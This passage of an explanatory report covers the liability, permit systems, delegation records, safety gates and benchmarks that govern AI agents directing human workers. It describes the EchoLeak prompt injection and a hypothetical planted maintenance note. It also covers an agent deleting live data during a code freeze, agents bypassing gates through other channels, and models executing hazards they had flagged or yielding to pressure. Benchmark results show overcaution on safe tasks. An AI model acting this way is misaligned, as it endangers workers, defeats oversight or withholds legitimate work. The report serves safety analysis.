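These obstacles also weaken the client's incentive to be careful. Suppose the freelancer has an even chance of identifying the client, an even chance of proving negligence if she does, and an even chance of being paid if she wins. She then recovers in one case out of eight, so an expected harm of $1,000 per job costs the client only $125. A job that would earn the client $500 before liability still earns $375. Unlike the water company, the client can therefore leave most of the harm out of its calculations.

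### What the marketplace study found

Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded every active public listing on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the platform launched. Each separately judged whether a listing was relevant to security, and they agreed closely (0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They sorted the abuse into six categories: account fraud, impersonation, reconnaissance, social-media manipulation, authentication bypass and referral fraud.

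Seven simple screening rules flagged 52 listings (17.2%), and the researchers judged 51 of these to be abusive. But their six categories add up to only 35 listings (11.6%), and the researchers do not reconcile the two totals. The single false alarm is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the listings, tested them on the same listings, and confirmed two borderline listings as abusive after the rules had flagged them. Only a trial on new listings would show how well the rules work.

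More than four-fifths of listings raised no flag, which gives some support to the founders' claim that most tasks are harmless. However, the study measured abuse, which mostly threatens third parties, not danger to workers. More than 90% of the tasks could be done remotely. One of the few physical errands, taking a cold drink to a man in Barcelona, counted as security-relevant although it posed little obvious danger to the worker. An honest request to inspect a roof could pass all seven rules despite the risk of a fall.

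The researchers propose several other controls:

- limits on how quickly each account can post
- human approval for listings above a risk threshold based on price, category or number of workers
- accurate labels that tell workers whether software posted the job
- warnings on risky categories of work
- protection against clients who cancel payment after workers have applied
- human approval on the agent's side before it can use a marketplace for high-risk tasks.

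A marketplace could extend the approval rule to physical danger by holding any job that involves heights, live electricity or confined spaces. Most of these controls look cheap, which weakens the case for waiting until harm is proved. Existing law might even encourage them. If a court decides that a platform owes its workers a duty of care, the platform will find it harder to justify not having a simple check that its competitors use.

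### Whether an unwitting worker and an AI agent leave nobody liable

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that the law can fail to find anyone responsible when an AI agent commits a crime in pursuing a lawful goal it was given, and hires people for tasks that each look innocent. Under UK criminal law, a worker who does not know about the crime is usually an "innocent agent", and the guilt passes to the person who used the worker. In an old English case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder, and the wife was not guilty. Software that gives a worker instructions cannot have a guilty mind, and its owner may have intended nothing unlawful.

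Krook counts 20 outcomes for the parties in five scenarios. The party is clearly liable in one outcome, possibly liable in ten, and not liable in nine. Five of those nine concern the AI agent itself, which Krook does not want the law to prosecute anyway. The count is also a poor measure of how victims would fare, because a victim needs only one liable party in each case.

It is harder for an owner to escape liability when someone is injured by accident, because negligence does not require a guilty mind. Krook argues that owners often cannot foresee what an autonomous agent will do, but English courts generally care more about whether the kind of harm was foreseeable than about the exact sequence of events. Someone who gives an agent money and permission to hire strangers for roof work can foresee a fall. Krook accepts that owners may be negligent about foreseeable steps, and that this will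 become easier to prove as the risks become better known. A business can also commit a safety offence without intending any harm.

Existing law still has a gap that undermines the claim that duties do not depend on the tool. If a client's employee carelessly sent the freelancer onto the roof, the client would normally be liable for the employee's mistake, a rule called vicarious liability. The taskforce concludes that this rule cannot apply to an AI system, because the system is not a person who can be liable. The freelancer would have to prove that the client itself was careless, for example in setting up the agent. A client that chose a reputable agent and set sensible limits might win, even though no careful dispatcher would have given the order. The technician does not face this problem because her employer's duty is non-delegable. Legislators could close the gap for freelancers by treating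 an agent's careless order as if an employee of its owner had given it.

That change would not help a freelancer who cannot find the owner, and Krook's argument is much stronger in her case. He points out that she may be the only identifiable person involved, which gives the police a reason to pursue her. He also thinks courts may eventually require workers to take reasonable care over orders from AI agents. It is fair to expect a freelancer to question an obviously suspicious job, but if she asks who wants the photograph, the same software that sent the order may answer.

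## Whether an order can be traced to someone who answers for it

The freelancer on the warehouse roof could not find out who wanted the photograph. At a well-run refinery, she would have had a document with the name and signature of the person who authorised the job. Dangerous industries have used such documents for decades, and electricity grids have strict rules for spoken commands. Software engineers are now working on an equivalent for AI agents.

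### The permit to work

A permit to work is a document that specifies what work will be done, when, and which parts of the plant are safe. Companies use permits for jobs such as welding, entering a tank, or cutting into a pipe carrying hazardous material. Britain's national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, explains in *Why are permit to work systems important?* that managers, plant operators and the people doing the job use permits to communicate. Permits also help to stop one crew's work from endangering another's.

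The person who issues a permit should be competent to judge the job and should not take part in it. *Permits To Work in Isolation*, a leaflet from Northern Ireland's safety regulator (HSENI), adds that nobody should issue a permit to themselves. By the same logic, software that decides on a repair should not also approve it.

Under Queensland Hydro's *Permit to Work Procedure* (2025), the permit issuer and the permit holder, who is in charge of the work, check the site preparations together, look for clashes with other work, and confirm any points at which the job must pause for further approval. The holder then signs the permit and accepts responsibility for the work. The company allows permits to be issued remotely if a handover on site is not practicable, so the issuer may not have seen the equipment.

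At the water company, the permit for pump 4 would list the power switch and the valves that isolate the pump, and it would have an expiry time. The IChemE Safety Centre, part of a professional body for chemical engineers, gives the example of high-risk permits that last up to 12 hours or until the end of the shift. If the bearing is still in pieces by then, the issuer suspends the permit, and nobody may continue until someone revalidates it. The outgoing crew has to leave the pump in a safe state, with clear instructions for the next crew.

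When the repair is finished, the technician formally hands the pump back to the operators, and the company closes the permit. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems*, a guide for assessors of major-hazard sites, tells them to check for this handover and confirm that the company keeps all its permits on file.

### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. They killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two members of a rescue crew. A public inquiry under the Scottish judge Lord Cullen sat for 180 days. Most of the physical evidence had sunk and none of the platform's senior managers had survived, so the inquiry could establish only the most likely cause of the first explosion.

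The Piper Alpha platform had two pumps for condensate, a liquid consisting mainly of propane. Pump A was out of service for maintenance on its drive coupling, but the work had not yet started. Under a separate permit, a crew had removed the same pump's pressure relief valve and put a blank cover over the open pipe. They could not finish by the end of the day shift. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), their supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators the status of the job. At the handover, the outgoing shift mentioned the pump but not the missing valve.

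At about 21:45 pump B stopped, and the night crew could not restart it. They knew that pump A was awaiting maintenance, but nobody had begun work on its coupling, so it was reasonable to consider using the pump. They apparently did not know about the valve. When they brought pump A back, condensate, perhaps as little as 30 kilograms, leaked past the cover, which the day crew had not fully tightened. It exploded at about 22:00.

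Each job had a permit, but neither permit referred to the other. The missing valve was also hard to notice because it belonged about eight metres above the pump and 15 metres away. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) explains that the safety office filed suspended permits by trade instead of location, so even an operator who went there to check pump A could have missed the second permit.

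A searchable database would have fixed the filing problem but might not have revealed the danger. The relief valve had its own number, PSV-504, so a search for pump A might have found only the coupling job unless somebody had recorded that both jobs affected the same equipment. An AI system that schedules repairs could make the night crew's mistake if it checks only the machine named in its order.

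The written procedure required maintenance and operations staff to inspect the site and sign off permits together, but the operators were busy with their own shift change, so maintenance supervisors often signed the permits and left them on a desk. Signatures and gas-test results were often missing. The Cullen inquiry found that the permit procedure was inadequate, that staff did not follow it, that they had not had enough training and that nobody monitored it. Managers had assumed that all was well because nobody reported a problem, although a fatal accident on the platform ten months earlier had exposed weaknesses in both permits and handovers.

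These failures explain the first leak much better than they explain the number of deaths. Pipelines from other platforms fed the fire, the platform's fire pumps were on manual control and out of reach, and 81 people died in the crew quarters waiting for instructions. Nobody had locked the valves that isolated pump A. A padlock on them could have prevented the restart, and therefore the leak, even if both permits had been lost.

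### Operating instructions on the North American grid

A permit covers a job that may last all day, but grid operators often need to give someone at another company a command that takes effect within minutes. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for these commands.

NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel to change or preserve the state of grid equipment. The definition separates orders from advice, since a discussion of possible options does not count. It also requires a person to give the command, so a message an AI system sends on its own would not qualify.

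A spoken instruction between two people has three parts:

1. The issuer gives the instruction, for example to open a particular circuit breaker.
2. The receiver repeats it, though not necessarily word for word.
3. The issuer confirms that the repetition is correct, or gives the instruction again.

If the receiver does not respond or does not understand, the issuer must take another action. Companies can use time-stamped voice recordings to prove that they followed the procedure. Investigators can also use the recordings to learn who gave a command and what the receiver understood.

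A receiver has to comply with an instruction unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If it can't comply, it must tell the issuer, who can then look for another solution before the problem on the grid gets worse. The rule also puts the refusal on record, with a reason that somebody can check later.

Most dispatch apps require much less. A technician who taps "accept" has shown only that she touched the screen. Having her type "pump 4" would not add much, because she could copy it from the order. It would be better to have her scan the plate on the pump when she arrives. The scan would reveal whether the software had confused pump 4 with pump 14 or sent her to the wrong building. It would not reveal that the bearing was healthy and the repair unnecessary, because repeating an instruction correctly does not show that the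 instruction was a good one.

### Giving authority to an AI agent

On the grid, the voice on the telephone belongs to someone the receiver can identify. When software sends the order, the record has to distinguish the agent from the party for whom it acts. Aggarwal (2026), in *IT Admin for the AI Workforce*, a talk by a co-founder of the software firm Decawork, separates four roles that companies easily confuse. At the water company they might look like this:

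| Role | Question | Water company |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Which agent is acting? | The dispatch agent |
| Subject | On whose behalf? | The maintenance department's account |
| Delegator | Who granted the authority? | The maintenance manager |
| Owner | Who is responsible for the agent? | The head of operations |

A repair ticket fits none of these roles. It may show why somebody delegated authority, but it can't be held responsible for the result. Aggarwal sells products in this area and so has a reason to emphasise the problem, but the distinctions are useful whoever provides the software.

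The agent proves its authority with a token, a digital file that a trusted server signs. The signature lets other systems check that the server issued the token and that nobody has altered it. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another without sharing a password. A 2020 extension, token exchange, lets an agent present its own token along with one for the party it acts for, and receive a new token that identifies both.

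The standard also allows what it calls impersonation, in which a server issues a token that identifies only the subject. The dispatch log would then show only the maintenance department's account, as though someone in the department had typed the order. For an order that could injure someone, a company should always use a token that also identifies the agent.

Agents can pass work to other agents, and the authority should shrink each time. Suppose the manager may order any repair at 40 sites. She lets a planning agent order pump repairs at ten of them until Friday, and the planning agent lets a dispatch agent order one bearing replacement until 14:00 today. If S₀, S₁ and S₂ are the sets of orders that the manager, the planning agent and the dispatch agent may give, then the rule is:

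S₂ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀

No grant may outlast the previous one or include an order that it excluded. Token exchange can record the whole chain but doesn't enforce these limits, so the server that issues the tokens must. The standard also requires the receiving system to base its decision on the subject and the current agent, and to treat earlier agents as information only. The list of earlier agents is therefore more useful to an investigator than as protection for the technician.

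A revoked token can still work until it expires. If the manager withdraws a 15-minute token after three minutes, a dispatch service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it for another twelve. The service can check the token with the issuing server for every order, but then it can't dispatch anybody when that server is down. Revoking the token also doesn't cancel existing orders, so the company has to withdraw those separately.

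Work on adapting these tools to AI agents is at an early stage. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues proposed linking three tokens, one for the user's identity, one for the agent's, and one in which the user grants the agent limited authority. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper for a proposed project and asked for comments on how organisations should identify, authorise and audit AI agents. This work mainly concerns access to data and software, and it gives no obvious role to the person who must carry out an order.

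### A sample record

Aggarwal's audit receipt connects the agent, the subject, the delegation, the plan and the requested action. A permit to work adds the people at the site and the state of the equipment. A record of an AI system's order needs the information in both. The example below returns to the case in which a jet of water broke a technician's arm after the software wrongly listed an upstream valve as closed.

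| Field | Entry | What it would settle after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Dispatch agent, version 3.2, for the maintenance department | Whether software or a person gave the order, and which version |
| Authorising person | Maintenance manager; approved bearing repairs as a class in March, did not see this order | Who answers for it, and what she actually approved |
| Scope | Isolate pump 4 and replace one bearing | Whether the technician was doing work that the system had ordered |
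| Expiry | 14:00 today | Whether the order was still valid |
| Evidence used | Bearing at 94°C at 11:12; upstream valve "closed", last confirmed nine days ago | Whether the order rested on wrong or old data |
| Limits checked | Not a confined space, according to the site register; no other open jobs on connected equipment | Which checks ran, and what information they used |
| Responder | Technician 212, authorised to isolate pumps | Whether the system chose somebody with the required authorisation |
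| Acceptance | 11:30; she asked about the valve, and the agent replied "closed" | What she knew, and whether she raised a concern |
| Changes | 11:45: agent added a seal replacement and kept the deadline | Whether the job grew after she accepted it |
| Closure | Stopped at 12:15 after an injury; valve found open; pump not returned to service | Whether the equipment is safe to use |

The "changes" entry is the most revealing. When the technician accepted the job, she had 150 minutes until the deadline and needed 145: 30 for the drive, 25 for lockout and 90 for the bearing. The new seal added 30 minutes, bringing the total to 175. That left her 25 minutes short, the same amount of time she needed for lockout.

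With that entry, an investigator would see more than a technician who skipped a pressure check, and would ask why the agent could add work without moving the deadline and who had allowed that. The investigator could use the "evidence" entry to find whoever was supposed to keep the valve data up to date. The record would give a court or an insurer better grounds for deciding who pays for the injury.

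The "authorising person" field has to show whether that person approved a type of job or a particular order. A name alone would suggest that the manager had looked at the valve data, when she had only agreed in March that the agent could order bearing repairs. She still answers for that decision, including letting the agent change jobs without asking anyone. The field could refer to the World Economic Forum's authorization profile, which has a named owner.

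Someone outside the dispatch system should also keep a copy. Otherwise the main evidence about a bad order would be a file that the company controls, written by the software that gave the order. The technician should receive her own copy when she accepts the job and a new one whenever the job changes. A freelancer's copy would have to identify a person or registered company.

### Orders with valid signatures

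An order can carry a genuine signature even if nobody in charge wanted it. Aggarwal describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider send an email containing hidden instructions. The assistant could then use the signed-in user's access to disclose private data, so the attacker did not need to steal a password or a token. In AI-directed work, a note in a pump's maintenance history could similarly contain an instruction to have someone open valve 7, and the agent could then issue that order with a valid signature.

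Aggarwal's remedy is to fix the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, and to have a gate compare each action with that plan. In his example, a request to reset one password contains a hidden instruction to switch off a security check for the whole organisation. The gate rejects this instruction because the plan covers only the password reset. It would reject the order to open valve 7 for the same reason.

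This works less well for repairs, which often change once the technician opens the pump and finds, say, a cracked coupling. A strict gate would block a new order to replace it, while a loose one would also let a false maintenance note expand the job. The company could treat her finding as a request for a new order, which a person must approve before she continues. That would take longer but keep the added work traceable.

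A limit in the record does not necessarily restrict the agent either. Aggarwal also recounts how a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted live data during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the program. The agent had received that instruction but still had access to the database. Replit later restored the data. Similarly, an entry such as "pump 4 only" does not restrict an agent if the dispatch service would also accept an order for pump 5.

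A named approver may not have examined the order either. H2tools (2025), a website on hydrogen safety, presents a discussion case in which a company appoints three extra approvers to handle the morning rush for permits. They sit in a conference room and sign each permit after a few cursory questions, without having seen any of the work sites. HSE recommends spreading jobs more evenly through the day or providing more approvers at busy times. The H2tools case shows why extra approvers are not enough if the company judges them by how quickly the queue moves.

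Software could make this worse by preparing a complete and convincing form for every job. On Piper Alpha, managers could have spotted trouble from the missing signatures. If the system fills in every field automatically, an auditor has to visit the site and compare the record with what people are doing there. The auditor should also check some jobs that went well, because a company that investigates only accidents will not learn how often people approve orders without reading them.

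### Proof demanded from workers

A record that protects a worker after an accident can also expose her to close monitoring while she works. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examines what task listings require workers to reveal or do to prove they finished a job. The study covers 779 listings collected on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. Two people coded each listing for 13 requirements, and a third settled their disagreements.

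| Requirement | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
| Photograph | 37.1% |
| Proof of identity | 30.9% |
| Video | 26.6% |
| Use of an external account | 24.4% |
| Repeated checks | 19.4% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% |

YeckehZaare also scored each listing's burden of proof from 0 to 5 and called scores of 4 and 5 severe. By that measure, 56.2% of the listings were severe. The figure calls for caution because the researcher chose the threshold without consulting workers, and a request for proof of identity is enough for a score of 4. That request may be intrusive for a survey but sensible when a worker is collecting a set of keys. Sometimes the required proof is the job itself, as when a client pays for a photograph of a building. More than half of the listings had already been cancelled, and the study did not examine what workers actually submitted.

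Nearly a third of the listings asked workers to prove who they were. The labels describing clients as human or as agents came from the clients themselves or from the platform, and no one independently verified them. A client can therefore demand proof of a worker's identity without revealing its own, even though the worker is the one who may be hurt.

Of the listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot, 75.0% required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3% of those labelled human. This is weak evidence that AI agents demand more, because the 72 agent listings came from only 20 displayed names and YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data. Removing the listings under a single name cut the share of agent listings with repeated checks from 38.9% to 8.3%, below the share for human clients. The proportion of listings with a severe score hardly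 differed between the two groups.

A marketplace could correct the imbalance by verifying each client's legal name, keeping it private, and releasing it to a worker who is injured or has a serious complaint. Workers would have someone to hold responsible, and honest clients would not have to put their home addresses on a public listing.

An employer also has to decide how much data to collect. To close the pump order, the water company needs a test reading and confirmation that the technician has removed her lock, but not a video of her working or a map of her movements for the rest of the day. The acceptance field is harder to decide on because her question about the valve is valuable evidence after an accident but could make her look slow or difficult in a performance review. If managers use these entries to rate her, she has a good reason to stop asking questions. The company should keep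 the entries out of performance ratings and delete them after a fixed period, unless an injury or dispute makes them relevant.

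## Whether safety limits can be written down and enforced

According to the record of the pump order, the software had checked that the pump was not in a confined space and that no other job affected connected equipment. Both entries could be correct and still not protect the technician, because no written rule required the deadline to leave time for lockout. A written limit works only if the company thought of it in advance, has the data to check it, and can stop an order that breaks it.

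### Six kinds of limit

Orders for physical work may need six kinds of limit. Software can check some of them almost completely and others hardly at all.

| Kind of limit | Example | What software can check | What only a person on site can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden tasks | Nobody enters a confined space alone | The type of job and the site register | Whether the job has turned into a different one |
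| Physical quantities | Stay 3 metres from a live line | Recorded values, such as a line's voltage or a pump's weight | The actual gap between the ladder and the line |
| Site conditions | No work at height in strong wind | Forecasts and the nearest weather station | Gusts, ice, a smell of gas, people walking below |
| Working time and pace | No shift longer than 12 hours | Clock-in times and the number of jobs | Tiredness, and hours worked for somebody else |
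| People present | Two people for work on live equipment | The roster and the location of their phones | Whether the second person is watching or has gone to the van |
| Spending | No more than $2,000 a visit | Every payment, if all of them go through one account | Whether the job needed the part |

Limits on spending and working hours are the easiest to automate because the company's own records contain most of the information needed to check them. Limits that depend on site conditions are the hardest, and the cases of the construction crew beside the transformer and the robotaxi in a dark junction both involved site conditions. A company could therefore automate most of its rules and still leave the technician to judge most of the danger.

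Writing a limit down for software to enforce also changes it, because software needs a condition it can measure. "Don't climb in bad weather" might become "don't climb if the nearest station reports wind above 12 metres per second". That rule can allow a climb in dangerous wind, since the station may stand in a sheltered valley 20 kilometres from the pole. The technician therefore needs the authority to apply a stricter limit than the written one.

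### An electrical repair ahead of a storm

Suppose that at 13:00 the water company's system is about to send two technicians to replace a fuse on a pole that supplies a pumping station. A thunderstorm is 40 kilometres away and approaching at 30 kilometres per hour. The company does not allow anyone on a pole when lightning is within 15 kilometres.

A gate that looks only at the storm's present position will approve the order, because 40 is more than 15. But the storm will come within 15 kilometres in 50 minutes, and the job takes 85: 20 for the drive, 15 to set up, 40 for the repair and 10 to come down and get clear. The technician would be 15 minutes into the repair when the order broke the limit. The gate has to test the whole job:

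T ≤ (D − L) ÷ v

T is the time until everyone is clear, D is the storm's distance, L is the limit and v is the storm's speed. Here the storm reaches the limit in (40 − 15) ÷ 30 hours, or 50 minutes. That is less than the 85 minutes until everyone is clear, so the gate holds the order.

A storm that appears during the repair requires a separate warning distance. The technician needs 10 minutes to come down, and the storm covers 5 kilometres in that time, so the warning must go out when the storm is still 20 kilometres away. If the storm might speed up to 45 kilometres per hour, the distance rises to 22.5 kilometres. The company should plan for the fastest plausible storm and allow extra time for a technician on a pole to notice the message.

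Software can do all of this with radar data and accurate job times. But it can't detect that a new storm has formed directly overhead, that the pole is rotten, or that the second technician has left to direct traffic. If the technician hears thunder while the app still shows the storm at 30 kilometres, she should come down.

### Instructions, gates and equipment

A company can put the storm rule in three places.

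| Place | The storm rule there | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | A sentence telling the model not to send anyone up a pole near lightning | Can cover similar cases that nobody listed | The model may misapply it |
| A gate outside the model | A program that compares radar data and job times with the limit | Treats every order the same way | Works only with the data it receives |
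| The equipment | A lifting platform that stays down while its lightning detector sounds | Works whatever the order says | Covers only that machine |

Instructions are the easiest option to put in place and the least dependable, and a model can also lose them, as Luna's forgotten handbook showed. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), measured how often models break a limit they have been given. The test used 164 pairs of a generated image and a stated limit, such as a robot's inability to lift more than 20 kilograms. Each model was asked to point to the objects that the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers broke the limit.

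More reasoning time lowered the rate, especially for small models. The researchers also trained one of Google's robotics models on only 200 examples, and it then broke fewer limits than any of the other major models. Training therefore helps, but the scores combine two errors, since a model may disregard the limit or misjudge an object's weight. Putting the rule in a gate prevents only the first error, so the water company also needs a register of its pumps' weights to prevent the second.

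Limits enforced by equipment, such as lockout, give the firmest protection, but no machine can detect that its operator is in her thirteenth hour of work. For most limits on orders to people, the gate is the strongest practical option.

### A gate tested in simulation

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (April 2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues tested a gate of this kind on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. An AI planner proposes an action, such as grasping an object. Ordinary software outside the planner checks whether the planner has permission and whether the site allows the action. The software can then allow the action, change it (by reducing the speed, for example), refuse it or refer it to a person. A monitor follows the robot while it works and can pause it.

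In 1,000 trials, the gate stopped 490 of 507 forbidden requests and none of the 493 permitted ones. Qin and colleagues expect it to refuse some permitted requests in real use, because the difference between permitted and forbidden requests was much clearer in their simulation than it would be on a real site.

A separate test covered risky requests in a space shared with people. The gate blocked every request that lacked approval, and without the gate all of those requests went ahead. A computer generated the approvals at random, with no person involved, so the test shows that the software waits for approval, but not whether a person would approve the right requests.

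The monitor caught 61.3% of the violations that began after work had started. That figure mostly reflects the fixed chance of noticing each violation that the researchers gave the monitor, which ranged from 30% to 90% across four types of site and averaged 60%. At the highest setting it caught 96.4%, but the study doesn't report how many false alarms came with that setting.

The weakest result, 24.8%, was for people who came too close to the robot. The monitor ignored them unless the site's profile described the space as shared with humans. A water company could make the same mistake if its gate checked for colleagues downstream only at sites marked as busy, because a mislabelled site would go unchecked even when someone was downstream.

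Two rival methods that checked requests only before a task started caught as many forbidden requests as the full system, but none of the later violations. A dispatch gate has the same limitation, because after it releases an order it usually receives no more information about the site unless the technician reports it.

A gate adds too little delay for speed to be a reason against using one. The checks took less than a millionth of a second, and Qin and colleagues expect a real robot's network to add well under a thousandth of a second. The delays Whatcott wants to remove come from waiting for people.

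A more serious problem is that an agent may bypass the gate. The researchers prove that no request can avoid their checks, but the proof assumes that the gate is the only route to the robot. An agent that directs people often has several ways to reach them. Luna could reach its staff through Slack, email and a phone line, and an agent with a payment card can hire a stranger. A gate in the dispatch software doesn't stop an agent from sending the same order by text message, so the company has to close the other channels or put a gate on each one.

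Someone also has to write the rules and decide what happens when the gate fails. The study suggests that safety specialists draft the rules, partly from existing standards, and revise them using records of past decisions. If the study's gate fails, all work stops. For the water company, stopping work would be safer than letting every order through, but crews can't wait for a software repair before fixing a burst main. The company would need a human dispatcher who can take over by telephone and apply the same limits from a printed list.

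### Corrections that fade

A supervisor may need to add a limit during a shift. Suppose she types "keep everyone off the north ladder" to the dispatch agent at 09:00. The agent's model has no memory of the day beyond the text it receives each time it plans. By 15:00 that text also includes hundreds of later readings and replies, and the model may give her message less weight than it did in the morning.

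Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Authority Injection*, an October study, propose storing such corrections outside the model. The supervisor fills in a form, and a server rejects it if a required field is missing. The server then places the stored correction at the top of every later prompt. The planner can read the record but can't change or delete it. There are three types:

- A constraint states a limit, such as not using the north ladder.
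- A priority makes a task more urgent, and lapses when the task is complete.
- A strategy guides how the planner shares out work, for example by keeping crews in separate districts. It lapses after a set number of planning rounds or when the mission ends.

A constraint outranks a priority, which outranks a strategy. For example, if a constraint prohibits using the north ladder, urgent work on a pump has to wait when that ladder is the only way to reach it.

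Tran and colleagues write that a constraint lasts until the operator lifts it, but their procedure also deletes it when the related job is complete. This needs to change before a company applies the procedure to people. If a supervisor records that a technician has hurt her wrist, closing her current job should not erase the record.

The researchers tested nine models in eight simulated scenarios, in which a planner assigned tasks to several robots. In one, the most urgent task was in a sealed room that no robot could reach. Some runs received the relevant correction as a stored record before planning began, and the comparison runs received none. The experiment therefore measured how much the correction helped the planner. It did not measure fading, which would require comparing the stored record with an ordinary typed message after many rounds of planning.

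Even with that advantage, the results were mixed. After excluding one run that hit its output limit, the success rate rose in 18 of the 71 pairs of results, fell in 13 and stayed the same in 40. In the sealed room, the case closest to a safety limit, four models did better with the record and none did worse.

The study's headline gain of up to 38% is a reduction in the amount of text the model has to process, not an improvement in safety. It came from OpenAI's GPT-4o in a narrow-corridor scenario, where the model's success rate fell from 100% to 57%. Most of the nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle the records better.

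Storing a correction stops it from getting lost, but the planner can still fail to follow it, because the record is only text in a prompt. The water company should therefore also send each constraint to the gate. The supervisor would fill in one form, which would add the north ladder constraint to the planner's prompt and make the gate block any order to climb it.

### Recognising danger that no rule mentions

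No list of limits covers every hazard, so it matters whether the model can recognise danger by itself. Models have done fairly well at this in multiple-choice tests for some time. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 questions about laboratory safety, and GPT-4o answered 86.55% of the text-only ones correctly. But when the models had to list the hazards in written scenarios without options to choose from, none scored above 70%. They were weakest at spotting improper operation, averaging 52.91%. A dispatch agent faces the harder task, because it too must identify hazards without a list of options.

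Jindal and colleagues found a similar drop as the task came closer to real work. They based 319 written scenarios on injury reports from American hospitals. Three leading models of 2025 picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The top models were right only about 74% of the time when they had to judge how a proposed action would change the risk, which is the judgement an order requires. Accuracy also fell by 27 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for OpenAI's GPT-5 when the models watched videos of accidents instead of reading about them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified, to within half a second, the last moment to prevent an injury in 56% of the videos.

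Tests from early 2026 support the same conclusion. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), which covered 22 models, GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of risky answers, at 9.02%. Most models did worse on following safety rules and working alongside people than on equipment hazards. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety research, reports that general-purpose models' safety performance fell by an average of 32.0% in the high-risk scenarios of *LABSHIELD* (2026), a test based on images of laboratories.

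By November 2026 the best models had largely stopped approving dangerous tasks, but they had become too cautious. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,632 robot tasks using generated images. To get full marks, a model had to choose the right type of response, explain the risk and propose a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall, with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences. It let a task proceed without a necessary safety step in fewer than 5% of cases, but it placed needless restrictions on 49.2% of safe tasks shown in single images and 42.1% of those shown in sequences. Supervisors would soon learn to dismiss warnings from a dispatch system that queried nearly half of all safe jobs.

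These tests ask a model what it would do. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) compared models' answers with what they did when they controlled a robot. Each of the 11 tasks hid a danger in an ordinary request, such as a request to make a buffer solution from two bottles that turn out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. The models first answered questions in a chat about an imaginary robot, and later directed a simulated arm step by step. Across six models, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models, whose developers publish the underlying files for anyone to run.

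| Model | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe with the arm | Safe tasks left unfinished with the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 2% | 80% | 9–12% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 12% | 80% | 9–12% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open) | 42% | 90% | 9–12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | 11–31% | 11–31% | 9–12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (closed) | 10% or less | 10% or less | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 10% or less | 10% or less | 28% |

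Few of these failures happened because the model missed the hazard. In 73% of the unsafe runs, it had flagged the hazard before acting. DeepSeek's model wrote that mixing the two liquids would release chlorine gas, then mixed them anyway. It reported afterwards, "The run sheet asks for exactly this, so I carried it out."

Some models also gave in when a simulated operator insisted. Most reversals followed a reassurance that contained no new information about the danger. With the arm, Claude Fable 5.2 did something unsafe on the original request in 2 of 220 runs, but gave in to pressure in another 54. The two GPT models never gave in, but they left more safe tasks unfinished than the other models did.

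A dispatch agent directs people instead of a robot arm, so the closest setting in the study is probably the one in which a model wrote a full list of commands for the robot. About 32% of those runs were unsafe. Eleven simulated tasks can't give the water company a reliable figure, but they do show that it should test its agent inside the dispatch software, because an agent that answers sensibly about chlorine in a chat may still send the work order.

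Because the models usually detect the hazard, Alt suggests checking each command against the records and setting rules for who may overrule a model's objection and what they must say when they do. At the water company, a supervisor who wants to release a job that the agent has flagged would have to name the hazard and state how the crew will control it.

### Pace as a safety limit

Dispatch software already counts jobs and minutes, so a maximum pace would be one of the easiest limits to enforce. But employers more often use those counts to set a minimum pace. A fast worker brings in more money straight away, while a back injury may take months to develop and have several possible causes.

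The best-known evidence concerns Amazon, which uses software to track how fast its warehouse staff work. In December 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* after an 18-month inquiry. They calculated that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. On its own, that comparison is weak evidence about the software, because warehouses also differ in size, in the goods they handle and in how carefully they report injuries.

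Amazon's internal studies, which the committee's staff obtained, are more informative. Project Soteria examined two temporary policies, extra time off and a pause in disciplining workers who missed speed targets. It linked both to fewer injuries and recommended keeping them, but managers declined. Project Elderwand estimated that workers who pick items from shelves brought to them by robots could safely make at most 1,940 of these repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or about one every 19 seconds if they took no breaks. According to the committee's staff, Amazon tested a way to keep workers below that number but chose not to adopt it, partly because of the effect on customers.

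Amazon said the report was factually wrong and relied on selective, outdated information. The company said a second team had reviewed Project Soteria and found its conclusions invalid. It added that its US recordable injury rate had fallen by 28% since 2019, and that an appeals board in Washington State had thrown out citations alleging a hazardous pace of work.

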